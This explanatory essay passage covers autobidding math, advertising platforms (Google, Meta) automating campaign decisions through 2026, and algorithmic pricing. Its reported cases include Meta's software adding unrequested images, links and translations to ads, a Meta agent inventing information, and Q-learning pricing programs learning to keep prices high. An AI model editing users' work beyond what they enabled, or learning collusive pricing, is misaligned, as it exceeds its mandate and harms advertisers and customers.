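Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a 2024 survey by researchers at Google, set out how an autobidder should choose its bids. Suppose at first that the agent knows every auction it will enter and the price of winning each one. Four quantities describe its task:

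- *q* is the number of sales it expects from winning a particular auction. If an advertisement has a 5 per cent chance of a click, and a click has a 10 per cent chance of a sale, *q* is 0.005.
- *p* is the price of winning that auction, which the highest competing bid sets.
- *B* is the budget.
- *T* is the target, the highest average cost per sale that the advertiser allows.

The agent chooses which auctions to win so that the total of *q* is as large as possible, subject to two constraints:

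total of *p* ≤ *B*

total of *p* ≤ *T* × total of *q*

Each purchase takes *p* out of the budget and uses up *p* − *Tq* of the room under the target. This amount is negative when *p* is less than *Tq*, so such a purchase creates room for more expensive ones.

The agent needs to know what it gives up elsewhere when it uses a dollar of budget or a dollar of room. Economists call these amounts shadow prices. Here, μ is the number of extra sales the agent could get from one more dollar of budget, and λ is the number it could get from one more dollar of room under the target. If a constraint has slack, its shadow price is zero. A purchase is worth making when it brings at least as many sales as it displaces:

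*q* ≥ μ*p* + λ(*p* − *Tq*)

Moving the terms with *q* to one side gives *q*(1 + λ*T*) ≥ (λ + μ)*p*. The highest price worth paying is therefore

bid = *q*(1 + λ*T*) / (λ + μ)

In a second-price auction, the agent can bid the most it would pay, and it will win exactly the auctions worth winning. This rule fails in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, so the agent should bid less than that maximum. Google's exchange for advertising space on other companies' sites switched to first-price auctions in 2019, so agents there need a more complicated rule.

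A real agent does not know the future, so it estimates μ and λ from past data and corrects them as it goes. If it has $100 for 1,000 auctions, it can spend an average of 10 cents on each. It raises μ to lower its later bids if it is spending faster than that, and reduces μ if it is spending more slowly. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) still describes autobidding as continual tuning of such numbers.

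### Meeting the target while losing money

Suppose the target is an average of $10 per sale and the budget is ample. Ten sales are available at $5 each, and any further sale costs $20. The agent buys the ten cheap sales for $50 and then five more for $100. It has fifteen sales for $150, an average of $10.

One more dollar of permitted spending would buy a tenth of a sale, because each extra sale costs $20 but raises permitted spending by $10. So λ is 0.1. The budget is not fully spent, so μ is zero. The rule then gives a bid of 20*q*, which means the agent will pay up to $20 for a sale even though its target is $10.

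If each sale is worth $12 to the advertiser, the ten cheap sales earn a profit of $70. The other five cost $100 and bring in only $60, so profit falls to $30. The advertiser's report shows an average cost of $10, which suggests a $2 profit on every sale. To find the loss, the advertiser has to compare two targets and notice that raising the target from $5 to $10 added five sales for $100. Advertisers can make this comparison with a Google simulator that estimates how a new target would change the number of sales, although the estimate comes from the company that sells the clicks.

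A tight budget used to protect some advertisers from this problem. If the same advertiser had only $40 a day, the agent would follow the rule by buying eight sales at $5, well below the target, for a profit of $56. Rijo (2026) reports in *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* that Google's system did lower its bids when a budget was tight. Google began to change this on 17 August 2026. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign with a $10 target that has been paying $5 a sale, whose cost per sale will move towards $10 after the change unless the advertiser lowers the target.

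The agent now bids roughly as if μ in the rule were zero, even when the budget is tight. If cheap and expensive sales appear in the same proportions as before, the advertiser's $40 buys about four sales instead of eight, and its profit drops from $56 to $8.

Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* says that the old behaviour confused advertisers and gave unpredictable results when they changed their budgets. Google promised to respect budgets and not to alter targets itself. It notified affected advertisers and, six weeks in advance, offered a tool for resetting targets. *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the rollout took ten days. Rijo, citing data from Smarter Ecommerce, a company that manages Google advertising for retailers, reports that the median campaign short of budget had been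 beating its target return by about 20 per cent and lost that surplus within three weeks. These figures cover only campaigns that one company can see, but they match what Google said would happen.

Advertisers nominally kept full control throughout, since they could change the target or bid by hand. To use that control, they had to read the notice and realise that a target entered long ago would now produce a different result. Correcting the target does work quickly. Rijo (2026), in *Google Ads PM says target or budget changes cause no learning period*, quotes Tal Akabas, a Google product manager, as saying that bids on steady campaigns scale in proportion to a new target.

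### When every bidder uses an autobidder

An agent that uses savings on cheap sales to pay for expensive ones can also crowd out other advertisers. Suppose a hotel and a bicycle-hire shop each have a target advertising cost of $10 a sale. A search engine auctions one day-long advertising slot beside searches for "hotel" and another beside searches for "bike hire". The "hotel" slot would bring the hotel ten sales and is free because nobody else bids for it. The "bike hire" slot would bring the shop ten sales but the hotel only one.

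If each business got its own slot, they would make twenty sales in total. The shop's agent bids $100 for "bike hire", the most its target allows. The hotel's free sales lower its average cost per sale, so its agent bids $150, wins and pays the search engine $100, the amount of the shop's bid. The hotel now has eleven sales at an average of $9.09. The shop's agent can't outbid it without paying $150 for ten sales, which would break its target. Neither agent can do better by changing its own bid, so total sales stay at eleven. If the hotel had bid only its target of $10 for the slot, the shop would have won and paid $10.

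The price of anarchy measures how bad such outcomes can get. It is the value of the best possible allocation divided by the value of the worst equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of bids in which no agent can do better by changing only its own bids, and value means the most that advertisers would pay, given their targets and budgets. In the example, the ratio is 20 to 11, or about 1.8, and it approaches 2 as the hotel's sales from "bike hire" searches shrink towards zero. Aggarwal and colleagues report that 2 is the limit for second-price auctions among agents that follow the bidding rule, so the market loses at most half the possible value. This is the worst case, and the loss in real auctions may be smaller.

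Other auction designs have different limits. The multi-position auction that search engines adopted has no finite limit in general. *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting* (2022) shows that an auction with two bidders can reduce the limit to about 1.9 by sometimes giving the slot, at random, to the lower bidder when the bids are close. A platform can lower the limit further by estimating what each slot is worth to each advertiser and using the estimates to set reserve prices, the minimum prices at which it will sell. If the estimates always fall between 80 and 100 per cent of the true value, the limit drops to 1.2.

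These results also assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, which they may never do. Aggarwal and colleagues describe work showing that two simple autobidders can settle on different outcomes depending on where they start, and that three can cycle forever. As in the Flash Crash, the market may fail to settle even when each program works as designed.

### Bidding when the auctioneer can change the rules

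Reserve prices improve efficiency in these models, but they also let a platform take more of an advertiser's profit. Under standard auction theory, an advertiser that wants profit should state the most it would pay for a sale, not a target average cost per sale. In *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world*, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), who both work at Google, explain why such an advertiser might still choose a target. Their argument depends on whether the platform can commit to the rules it has announced.

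In one model, the platform first announces a reserve price. The advertiser submits either a maximum price per sale or a target average. The platform can then change the reserve price before the auction runs.

Suppose a single advertiser values each sale at $12, and the prices of available sales are spread evenly, with one sale for each dollar of price. Six sales are available for $6 or less, and twelve for $12 or less. If the advertiser submits a maximum of $12, the platform can raise the reserve to $12 and take all the advertiser's profit. The advertiser expects this and submits $6 instead. The platform then sets the reserve at $6, and the advertiser gets six sales at that price, so each side makes $36.

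Suppose the advertiser instead submits a target average of $6. The platform earns $6 on every sale, so it wants to sell as many as possible. Raising the reserve would make the cheap sales more expensive, and the agent could then buy fewer sales within its $6 average, so the platform sets the reserve at zero. The agent buys twelve sales at prices from almost nothing to $12, averaging $6, and each side makes $72. The advertiser does as well as it would have by stating its true maximum to a platform it could trust.

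Mehta and Perlroth prove that the advertiser always prefers the target when it is the only bidder. With several bidders, this still holds if the platform can set a separate reserve for each advertiser and each search. The platform often earns more too, though not for every spread of prices. For the advertiser to prefer the target, it only has to believe that the platform might change the rules.

They acknowledge that the model covers a single round, and that real advertisers can run experiments over time or rely on outside audits. The advertiser also has to know enough about prices to choose $6. If it entered the full $12 that a sale is worth, the agent would spend until the average reached $12 and leave no profit. The model also assumes that the agent faithfully meets the target, while the auctioneer may change the reserve price. On Google, the same company runs both the autobidder and the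 auction, and the August 2026 change altered how the autobidder treats targets.

PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling* reports that an American court found Google had used "pricing knobs" to raise the prices of text advertisements in small steps, so that advertisers would take the increases for ordinary fluctuations. The court ruled in August 2024 that Google was a monopolist and entered a six-year final judgment on 5 December 2025, according to Badini's *Antitrust remedies in United States v. Google*.

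A court now requires Google to publicly disclose changes to its auctions, to stop it from raising prices by "secretly fine-tuning" them, according to the ruling as quoted in The Current. Disclosure makes Google's commitments easier to check. But the court did not require Google to give advertisers detailed data on individual searches, so they will still struggle to check the price of a particular click. An autobidder can also change without any change to the auction, and Google described its August 2026 update as a change of this kind.

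### Choosing what to tell the agent

An advertiser who has handed over every bid to an agent still chooses what to tell it, and telling it the truth is not always best. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, call this choice a "meta-game". Each user gives an agent private information, such as the value of a click. The agents then play against each other repeatedly, learning from past rounds. Each user's gain depends on the true value, not the reported one.

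The agents are regret-minimising, meaning that over time each does about as well as the best single fixed action would have done against the others' actual moves. Such an agent adapts to its rivals but does not account for how its own moves affect what they learn, although its user can.

The companion paper, *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021), gives an example in a repeated second-price auction. A click is worth 40 cents to one advertiser and 50 cents to its only rival. If both tell their bidding agents the true value, the 40-cent advertiser always loses. If it instead tells its agent that a click is worth $1, the agent learns to bid between 50 cents and $1 and wins almost every time. The rival's agent now loses whatever it bids, so high bids do no better than low ones, and its bids spread out between zero and 50 cents. The winner pays the rival's bid,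 which averages about 27 cents, so the lie earns it about 13 cents a click.

Kolumbus and Nisan find that in a first-price auction for a single item, users do best by telling their agents what the item is truly worth to them, at least with a common type of learning agent whose bids settle down. This reverses the usual advice for people who bid for themselves, which is to bid their true value in a second-price auction and less than that in a first-price one. When a first-price auction sells two advertising positions, however, users again gain by misreporting their value. In simulations with two equal bidders, the platform received 31 per cent of the total value when both were honest, but only 11 per cent when each reported the value that served it best.

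Lying can also hurt everyone who does it. Kolumbus and Nisan consider two firms whose agents decide how much to produce, where higher output lowers the market price. If one firm understates its costs, its agent produces more, the other firm's agent learns to produce less, and the first firm's profit rises by 12.5 per cent. If both firms choose their best lie, they overproduce, so customers gain from a lower price but each firm earns 28 per cent less than if both had been honest. In another family of games, where the players' interests are opposed, either user can gain by lying alone, but if both choose their best lie, they earn exactly what they would have earned by being honest.

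In all these cases, lying to one's own agent helps only if it changes what the rival's agent learns to do. If the rival's agent has one action that is best whatever anyone else does, it will learn that action anyway, and the lie gains nothing.

The auction results involve two bidders with fixed values. Kolumbus and Nisan expect revenue losses to be smaller in real advertising auctions, which have many bidders with varying values, but they doubt that the losses are negligible. They also cite studies of large advertising datasets in which bids were consistent with regret minimisation. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) extends the question to target bidding, where an advertiser might gain by misreporting its target.

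Few advertisers could work out a profitable lie in advance, because whether a lie is profitable depends on their rivals' valuations and on how the rivals' software learns. In 2006, Yahoo still let advertisers see one another's bids, but Google did not.

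## How advertising platforms took over the rest of the campaign, 2015 to 2026

An advertiser that hands its bidding to an autobidder still has to decide who should see its advertisement, where it should appear, what it should contain and how to divide the budget. Between 2015 and 2026, Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, automated large parts of these decisions too. They used platform agents, which are run by the company that also runs the marketplace. A platform can change its agent or remove a setting for every advertiser at once.

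These decisions tend to move to the platform in stages. At first the advertiser makes the choice by hand. The platform then offers to make it automatically, and later does so unless the advertiser objects. Sometimes it finally removes the manual setting. Once automation is the default, advertisers can delegate a decision without knowing it. By December 2026, most settings had stopped short of the last stage:

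| Decision | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the advertisement | In AI Max campaigns, software looks beyond the advertiser's keywords; advertisers can block particular searches | In Advantage+ campaigns, most targeting is only a suggestion; location and minimum age still bind |
| Where it appears | In Performance Max campaigns, software divides the money between Google's services | Software chooses in most types of campaign; some account-wide blocks remain |
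| How much to spend | The advertiser sets the total | The advertiser sets the total; software can divide it within a campaign |
| What it contains | Software can write text, which advertisers can review | Software can alter text and images, sometimes by default; advertisers can switch this off |

### What Google added and removed, 2015 to 2020

For *How Feature Changes of a Dominant Ad Platform Shape Advertisers' Human Agency*, Salminen, Jansen and Mustak (2022) read 362 articles from two trade news sites, each about a change to Google's advertising platform. They judged whether each change gave advertisers more choice, less choice or neither.

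| Year | Changes reported | Reduced choice | Increased choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 4 (6.6%) | 51 (83.6%) |
| 2016 | 86 | 11 (12.8%) | 66 (76.7%) |
| 2017 | 66 | 18 (27.3%) | 41 (62.1%) |
| 2018 | 65 | 21 (32.3%) | 29 (44.6%) |
| 2019 | 47 | 8 (17.0%) | 31 (66.0%) |
| 2020 | 37 | 13 (35.1%) | 12 (32.4%) |

Of the changes, 63.5 per cent increased choice, although the researchers had expected most to reduce it. The share that reduced choice rose from 6.6 per cent in 2015 to 35.1 per cent in 2020, with a dip in 2019. Much of that rise came from a drop in new features. Google made 11 changes that reduced choice in 2016 and 13 in 2020, while the number that increased choice fell from 66 to 12.

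The count weights every change equally, although some mattered far more than others. Stopping advertisers from using emojis, as Google did in 2016, mattered much less than its decision in 2020 to stop showing them many of the rarer searches that had triggered their advertisements. A bicycle shop that cannot see those searches may never learn that it is paying for clicks from people who want motorbikes. Google also made highly automated "smart" campaigns the default for new advertisers that year, and began to apply some of its own recommendations to advertisers' accounts without recording the edits in the account's change history, so advertisers had trouble working out what to reverse.

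Salminen and colleagues counted new automatic bidding strategies as an increase in choice because advertisers could ignore them. The researchers acknowledge, however, that a new feature can also replace work that people used to do.

They also surveyed 193 people who had used Google Ads. On average, these advertisers rated the importance of keeping control at 4.2 out of 5. They cared most about controlling targeting, then budgets, and least about setting keyword bids and choosing which of their advertisements to show. One wanted full control over money because "if Google is going to rip me off, it would be with money". The group as a whole did not feel that Google had overruled them, and most liked its recommendations. Their answers differed most on whether they feared that software would replace them and whether Google had reduced their control.

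Salminen and colleagues sorted the answers by attitude into three groups. "Tinkerers" enjoy testing and adjusting campaigns by hand. "Instrumentalists" want good results and do not mind how they get them. "Shepherds" let the software run within limits they set, such as a cap on bids.

The survey measured how much control advertisers thought they had, and Salminen and colleagues note that advertisers may imagine they control things they do not. The advertisers also answered before the largest changes. Both platforms later automated decisions including targeting, which these advertisers most wanted to keep.

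### Performance Max and AI Max

Google's next products automated several decisions at once. Performance Max, which Google opened to all advertisers in 2021, runs a single campaign across search results, YouTube, Gmail and other services, and software decides how much to spend on each. AI Max, introduced in 2025 for search advertising, finds relevant searches beyond the advertiser's keywords, adapts the advertisement's text and can choose which page of the advertiser's website it links to. If a bicycle shop bids on "touring bike", the software might show its advertisement to someone who searches for "cycling across France", with a new headline and a link to the shop's luggage racks.

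AI Max began as an option, but in August 2026 Google announced that it would start moving some campaigns to it automatically in September (Adegbola, *Google sets AI Max migration timeline for Search campaigns*, 2026). The move covered campaigns that already used one of two older features, according to KampaignLab's *AI Max Is Now the Default for Some Google Search Campaigns* (2026). One was broad match set for a whole campaign, which lets Google show an advertisement for searches related to its keywords. The other was automatically created assets, which are text that Google writes. Advertisers could not opt out of the move.

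An advertiser that had once accepted one optional feature therefore received several others with it. When it accepted the first, it could not have known that the others would follow.

Dynamic Search Ads is an older format that builds advertisements from the contents of a website. Google extended the deadline for replacing it with AI Max to February 2027, according to Osmundson (2026), in *Google Extends Dynamic Search Ads Migration Deadline*. Advertisers can compare the two systems by running them side by side, but only until then. Google has published instructions for such experiments, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Ads On How To Test AI Max Against Dynamic Search Ads*.

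Advertisers can still check and restrict AI Max by blocking unwanted searches, limiting which brands their advertisements appear alongside in searches, and reviewing the generated text. MediaPost's *Google Ads Enhances AI Max, Enables Unified Reporting* (2026) describes a single reporting system that Google added in September to help advertisers judge the results.

Osmundson (2026), in *Google Ads AI Max Is Making More Decisions For You*, advises advertisers to also check the quality of their enquiries. A driving school might tell the agent to get as many completed enquiry forms as possible. If the agent finds that 15-year-olds fill in forms readily, its figures will improve while the school gains no pupils, and only someone who follows up the enquiries will notice.

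Salminen and colleagues recommended that platforms make changes optional when they affect advertisers' choices, and let advertisers run their own experiments. With AI Max, Google has done better at letting advertisers run experiments than at making changes optional.

### An old target with a new effect

Google changed target bidding on 17 August 2026. It removed no settings, but campaigns that had been beating their targets on a tight budget can now get fewer sales for the same money. For example, a campaign with a $100 budget and a target of $10 per sale that had been getting 20 sales at $5 each moves towards 10 sales at $10 each. Google receives $100 either way, but an advertiser that still wants 20 sales must spend $200 at the new cost.

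Instead of lowering its target, the advertiser can switch to a strategy with no target that aims for as many sales as the budget will buy. Google's tool for resetting targets made no recommendation for campaigns with fewer than seven sales, because their results are hard to predict. The smallest advertisers, who are least likely to employ a specialist, therefore had to work out a target themselves. Google also warned that its forecasts might be inaccurate from 17 to 31 August, the two weeks when advertisers most needed them.

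Google recommends waiting one or two conversion cycles, the usual time between a click and a sale, to see the effect of the new bidding. *Bid controls shrink as ad measurement breaks* (Rijo, 2026) estimates this wait at 30 to 60 days. During that period, Google was also due to remove a language setting from search campaigns and begin the automatic moves to AI Max. If an advertiser's cost per sale rose in September, any of these three changes could have been responsible. In Performance Max, the new bidding could also shift money between Google's services, which made the figures even harder to interpret.

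### Meta's Advantage+

In March 2022, Meta grouped its automatic advertising tools under the name Advantage. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining Advantage+* that Meta labels a feature Advantage if it widens a choice that a person has made, and Advantage+ if it replaces that choice.

Advantage+ shopping campaigns followed that August. The advertiser provided a budget and some images and text, and the software tested up to 150 combinations. It also chose the placements, the places where an advertisement can appear, such as the Instagram feed or Facebook search results. Meta later let advertisers rule out five placements, though only for their whole account, according to Jon Loomer Digital, an advertising consultant's website.

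In 2025, Meta began to replace its separate manual and automatic procedures with a single one. Under Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads*, a campaign now counts as Advantage+ if three settings are automatic:

- **Budget.** The advertiser sets one budget for the campaign, and software divides it between groups of advertisements.
- **Audience.** Software treats most of the advertiser's targeting as a suggestion, although location and minimum age remain firm limits.
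- **Placement.** The campaign excludes no placements, so its advertisements can appear anywhere on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and Threads, and in other companies' apps.

A campaign loses its Advantage+ status if the advertiser makes even one manual choice, such as excluding a placement while leaving the budget and audience to the software.

Meanwhile, the manual settings became less precise. In January 2025, Meta removed an option for excluding people with particular interests or characteristics from an advertisement's audience. A shop that sold guitars to beginners could no longer use it to exclude professional musicians. According to PPC Land, Meta said that campaigns performed 22 per cent better without these exclusions. That October, Meta merged some of its targeting interests. According to its *Version 24.0*, older campaigns that used the affected interests would stop running by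 15 January 2026 unless advertisers updated them.

Meta has since offered finer targeting, but only within broad audiences. In October 2026, it began testing a feature that lets advertisers set an age range and gender for each advertisement. To use it, an advertiser must leave the group containing the advertisement open to all genders and to an age range that starts at 25 or below and runs to 65 (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's per-creative audiences force ad sets to stay open to all genders*). Meta has not explained how its software treats the narrower choice. In November, the company also began widening new sales campaigns aimed at particular devices unless the advertiser prevents this (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's API v27 may add catalog products to new ads by default*).

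### How Meta removed the choice of placement

Ad placement went furthest through the stages, starting as a manual setting that was eventually removed. Jon Loomer Digital's *Meta Removing Manual Placements?* describes a version of Meta's advertising tool that labelled manual placements "not recommended" and hid them behind several menus. To exclude a placement in that version, an advertiser had to open each app's list separately.

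In October 2025, Meta introduced an option to spend up to 5 per cent of a campaign's budget on each placement the advertiser had excluded. With four excluded placements, up to $200 of a $1,000 budget could go to them. PPC Land reports that the option was on by default in campaigns for sales and leads (enquiries from possible customers). Meta (2025) told developers that it would be off unless advertisers requested it through the new software tools. These accounts could both be correct if the option was on by default only for campaigns set up on Meta's own screens.

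Then Meta began to remove placement exclusions altogether. *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on 20 August that some advertisers had received notices of the change that gave no date. By 12 October, Meta had removed the setting from campaigns for sales, leads, app promotion and engagement, according to *Meta offers updated ad placement control guidance* (Hutchinson, 2026). Awareness and website traffic campaigns still had it. *Meta Removes Placement Exclusions* (Nirav R., 2026) adds that advertisers in the affected campaigns could also no longer exclude whole platforms, devices and operating systems.

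Meta suggests "value rules" as a partial substitute. These let an advertiser lower its bids for a placement by up to 90 per cent. With the maximum cut, the software would bid $1 for a thousand views instead of $10. The advertisement would appear there less often, but it could still appear when nobody else bids more than $1. That may be enough for an advertiser that thinks the placement is poor value, but not for a bank that must keep an advertisement off it for legal reasons.

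Advertisers can still block certain publishers and sensitive content for an entire account, but an agency that runs several clients' campaigns from one account cannot apply a block to only one client. Meta warns that it cannot guarantee every publisher will meet an advertiser's standards.

### Who answers for an advertisement that software has changed

Meta's software also edits the advertisements themselves. In June 2026, the company introduced more tools for creating advertisements, testing them and generating text (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). Advertisers can give some of these tools instructions about logos, colours and tone, and a list of words to avoid (MediaPost, *Meta To Advertisers*).

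Some advertisers found that Meta's software had made edits they had not asked for. In *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, Rijo (2026) describes how Bookshop.org, an online bookseller, found an illustration that nobody at the company had made in one of its advertisements. An account update had switched on the feature that added it. Exverus, an advertising agency, said that the software had added links, translations and images, sometimes where nobody had enabled these features. The agency withdrew live advertisements to remove the additions. In another case that June, the software altered an image for the outdoor retailer REI to fit a placement and produced a physically impossible bicycle.

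These cases show that an advertiser can approve one advertisement and pay for another, but not how often such edits go wrong.

Meta planned to introduce new terms on 30 October 2026, including a section on AI features. Rijo, citing the trade magazine Adweek, reports that advertisers would have become "solely responsible" for whatever Meta's AI created or changed, even if Meta had switched on the feature. Adweek quoted earlier wording that made advertisers responsible only when they chose to use the AI tools, but PPC Land could not find that wording in Meta's terms of March 2024.

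The new terms did not take effect. After publishers complained about another clause, which let Meta's software copy material from websites, Meta moved the start date to 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints*). Meta postponed the terms indefinitely after regulators asked for details (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta delays commercial terms update indefinitely*). The advertising terms still in force already allow Meta to collect material from advertisers' websites, including to train AI (Southern, 2026, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*).

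Meta's existing terms also leave advertisers with much of the risk. They limit what Meta owes an advertiser to $100 or the fees the advertiser paid over the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Advertisers must cover Meta's costs if someone else brings a claim over their advertisements.

Suppose a furniture shop spent $20,000 with Meta last year, and a translation feature turns "water-resistant" into "waterproof". If a customer sues the shop and wins $50,000, the shop could recover at most $20,000 from Meta under the contract, and only if it showed that Meta was at fault. If the customer sued Meta instead, Meta could ask the shop to pay.

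In principle, an advertiser could check every version before accepting responsibility for it. In August 2026, lawyers in a San Francisco class action counted 1,820 possible combinations of one advertiser's material on Meta and argued that automation made the case against it worse, as Rijo reports in the August article. Checking them all at five seconds each would take about two and a half hours, and the advertiser would have to start again whenever the software changed an image.

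### Why the platforms automated, and why advertisers went along

Meta's main argument is that automation works better. Meta's *Introducing New Automation Tools to Increase Sales and Drive Growth* (2022) reports that Advantage+ shopping campaigns cut the cost per purchase by 12 per cent compared with advertisers' usual campaigns in 15 A/B tests, which run two versions at the same time on separate groups of people. Meta (2024) cited a 17 per cent lower cost per action and a 32 per cent higher return on advertising spending. In another experiment, automatic placements lowered the cost per action by 11.7 per cent on average. Meta did not publish the size of that experiment or explain how the other advertisers had chosen their placements.

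A lower cost per purchase can also come from advertising to people who would have bought anyway. Suppose a shop spends $5,000 on advertising and gets 100 sales, all from new customers, at a cost of $50 each. An automatic campaign that lowers the cost per purchase by 12 per cent brings in about 114 sales for the same money, at $44 each. But if 30 of those come from regular customers who needed no advertisement, the shop has gained only 84 sales, at about $60 each, which is about 19 per cent more than the original $50.

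There is no evidence that this happened in Meta's 15 tests. Advertisers could once guard against it by capping the share of their budget that went to existing customers, but Meta's new campaign structure has no equivalent cap.

**Lost tracking data** gave the platforms another reason to automate. In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused, so Meta could no longer follow them from an advertisement to a purchase. Nicola Mendelsohn, a Meta executive, told AdExchanger that measuring performance "did get harder" and presented AI as part of the response. Meta can estimate some of the missing purchases by combining data from many advertisers, which no single advertiser could do. Manual targeting therefore became less effective even for people who were good at it, and switching the automation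 off could not restore their old results.

This explanation fits Meta after 2021 better than it fits Google before then. Salminen and colleagues found the word "automatic" in 18.5 per cent of their articles on Google and "privacy" in only 3.6 per cent. Word counts are crude evidence of a company's motives, but they suggest that Google was automating for other reasons before Apple's change.

**Competitive pressure** is harder to measure. Much as with bidding, a shop whose rivals earn more from each view has a reason to automate too. Meta said in 2026 that advertisers were spending through Advantage+ at an annual rate of more than $75 billion, up from $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025. That was nearly a third of Meta's advertising revenue, judging by its $59.36 billion in the second quarter. But the figure includes both advertisers who feared losing business and those who accepted a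 default.

Marketers seem less willing to delegate when doing so requires them to act. Rijo's August article reports a survey of 500 marketing professionals in which 91 per cent used AI tools but only 6 per cent acted on the tools' recommendations. This seems at odds with the earlier survey, in which respondents viewed Google's recommendations warmly, though they could like the advice without following it. Defaults therefore also seem important, because they take effect without anyone having to act on a recommendation.

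**Meta's own interest** best explains why it would remove a setting instead of just recommending against it. If automatic placement saves most advertisers 11.7 per cent, they already have good reason to choose it, so removing the setting mainly affects those who had another reason to exclude a placement, such as a legal duty or concern for their reputation.

Having more bidders also raises prices. Suppose two retailers would each pay $8 for a thousand views in Facebook search results, but one has excluded that placement. In a second-price auction with a $2 minimum, the other retailer gets the views for $2. If the exclusion ends and both bid, the winner pays $8.

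In October 2026, Meta reported that its quarterly advertising revenue had grown by 26 per cent, more from higher prices than from showing more advertisements. That is consistent with the incentive but doesn't prove it, because advertisers will also pay more for advertisements that work better. Meta could also argue that its software learns more when it can try every placement. Still, other platforms have automated without removing this control. In August 2025, Microsoft added lists that can block up to 10,000 websites, and that December Amazon gave advertisers new ways to exclude content.

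### Agents that buy from several platforms

Each platform's agent works mainly with the advertising space its own company sells, so advertisers have still had to divide their money between platforms. AI agents can now help with that too. PPC Land reports that Meta put Manus, an AI agent, into its advertising tool in February 2026. In April, Meta opened its advertising system to outside agents, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. An outside agent with access to several platforms could compare their results, move money between them and prepare new advertisements.

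An outside agent can save the advertiser hours of work, but it can only use the settings each platform offers. If Meta no longer lets advertisers exclude a placement, the agent can't exclude it either. The outside agent would then be giving instructions to Meta's, and the advertiser would be two steps away from choosing where its advertisement appears.

Buying agents also need a common way to ask sellers what space is available, agree on terms and collect results, but the industry has not settled on one. Rijo reports that in August 2026 a standards body found that its own specification for agents duplicated a rival's on 13 functions. An agent built for only one specification may be unable to deal with sellers that use the other, which would leave it fewer sellers to choose from on the advertiser's behalf.

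Meta's engineers have been cautious with one of their own agents. Rijo describes how they split it into 14 specialised agents after it began to invent information in real use. Ordinary software with fixed rules now assigns the work, and only one of the seven steps relies on a language model's reasoning. About a third of the system's changes still need significant human editing.

An agent that moves money between platforms also depends on their reports. Suppose a shop spends $1,000 on Google and $1,000 on Meta, and each platform reports 50 sales. That looks like 100 sales at $20 each, but the shop's own records show only 70 sales from people who saw an advertisement. Thirty customers saw advertisements on both platforms, so both counted them. The real cost is about $29 a sale. If a sale is worth $25 to the shop, an agent that relied on the reports would recommend spending more on a campaign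 that was losing money.

*Meta removes the option for advertisers to exclude ad placements and platforms* (Drecksler, 2026) recounts an interview in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described how he expects advertising to work once it is fully automated. A business would supply an objective and a bank account and read the results, without creating advertisements, choosing an audience or measuring anything itself. A shop that worked this way would have no separate record to help it identify the 30 sales that both platforms had counted.

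## Pricing algorithms and their effect on rivals, 2011 to 2026

Sellers also use software to set prices. A pricing algorithm often uses rivals' prices as an input, so one seller's program can react to another's.

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book that cost $35.54 second-hand. The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes working out the cause by watching the page. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

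0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The prices rose by almost 27 per cent a day, doubling about every three days. Early on, Eisen saw bordeebook's price reach $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds of increases would bring it to about $23.7 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

Each rule made some sense on its own. Profnath probably wanted to be slightly cheaper than its only competitor. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and would have to buy profnath's copy to fill an order, so it needed a markup. But two such rules together push prices up without limit if the product of their multipliers is greater than 1, and neither seller had set a maximum price. On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

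A price of $23 million does little harm because nobody pays it. Software that keeps prices 10 per cent too high could cost customers far more, and the overcharge would be harder to notice.

### How two programs learned to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without being told to. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. In the main simulation, two firms sold similar products, and each chose from 15 prices.

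Each program kept a table. It had a row for every pair of prices the two firms might have charged in the last period (15 × 15 = 225 rows) and a column for each price the program could charge next. Each cell held an estimate of the total profit that would follow from choosing that price, with later profits counting slightly less. In every period, the program went through four steps:

1. It found the row for the last two prices.
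2. It chose the price with the highest estimate in that row, or occasionally a random price.
3. It received its profit and saw what its rival had charged.
4. It corrected the estimate in the cell it had just used.

The correction mixed the old estimate with the new experience:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the next row)

For example, if the old estimate was 6.00, the profit was 0.30 and the best estimate in the next row was 6.20, the new estimate would be about 6.03. At first, the programs always chose prices at random. They did so about 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 periods and less than 2 per cent of the time after a million.

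The programs could not communicate and knew nothing about the market beforehand. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and measured the result as a profit gain:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

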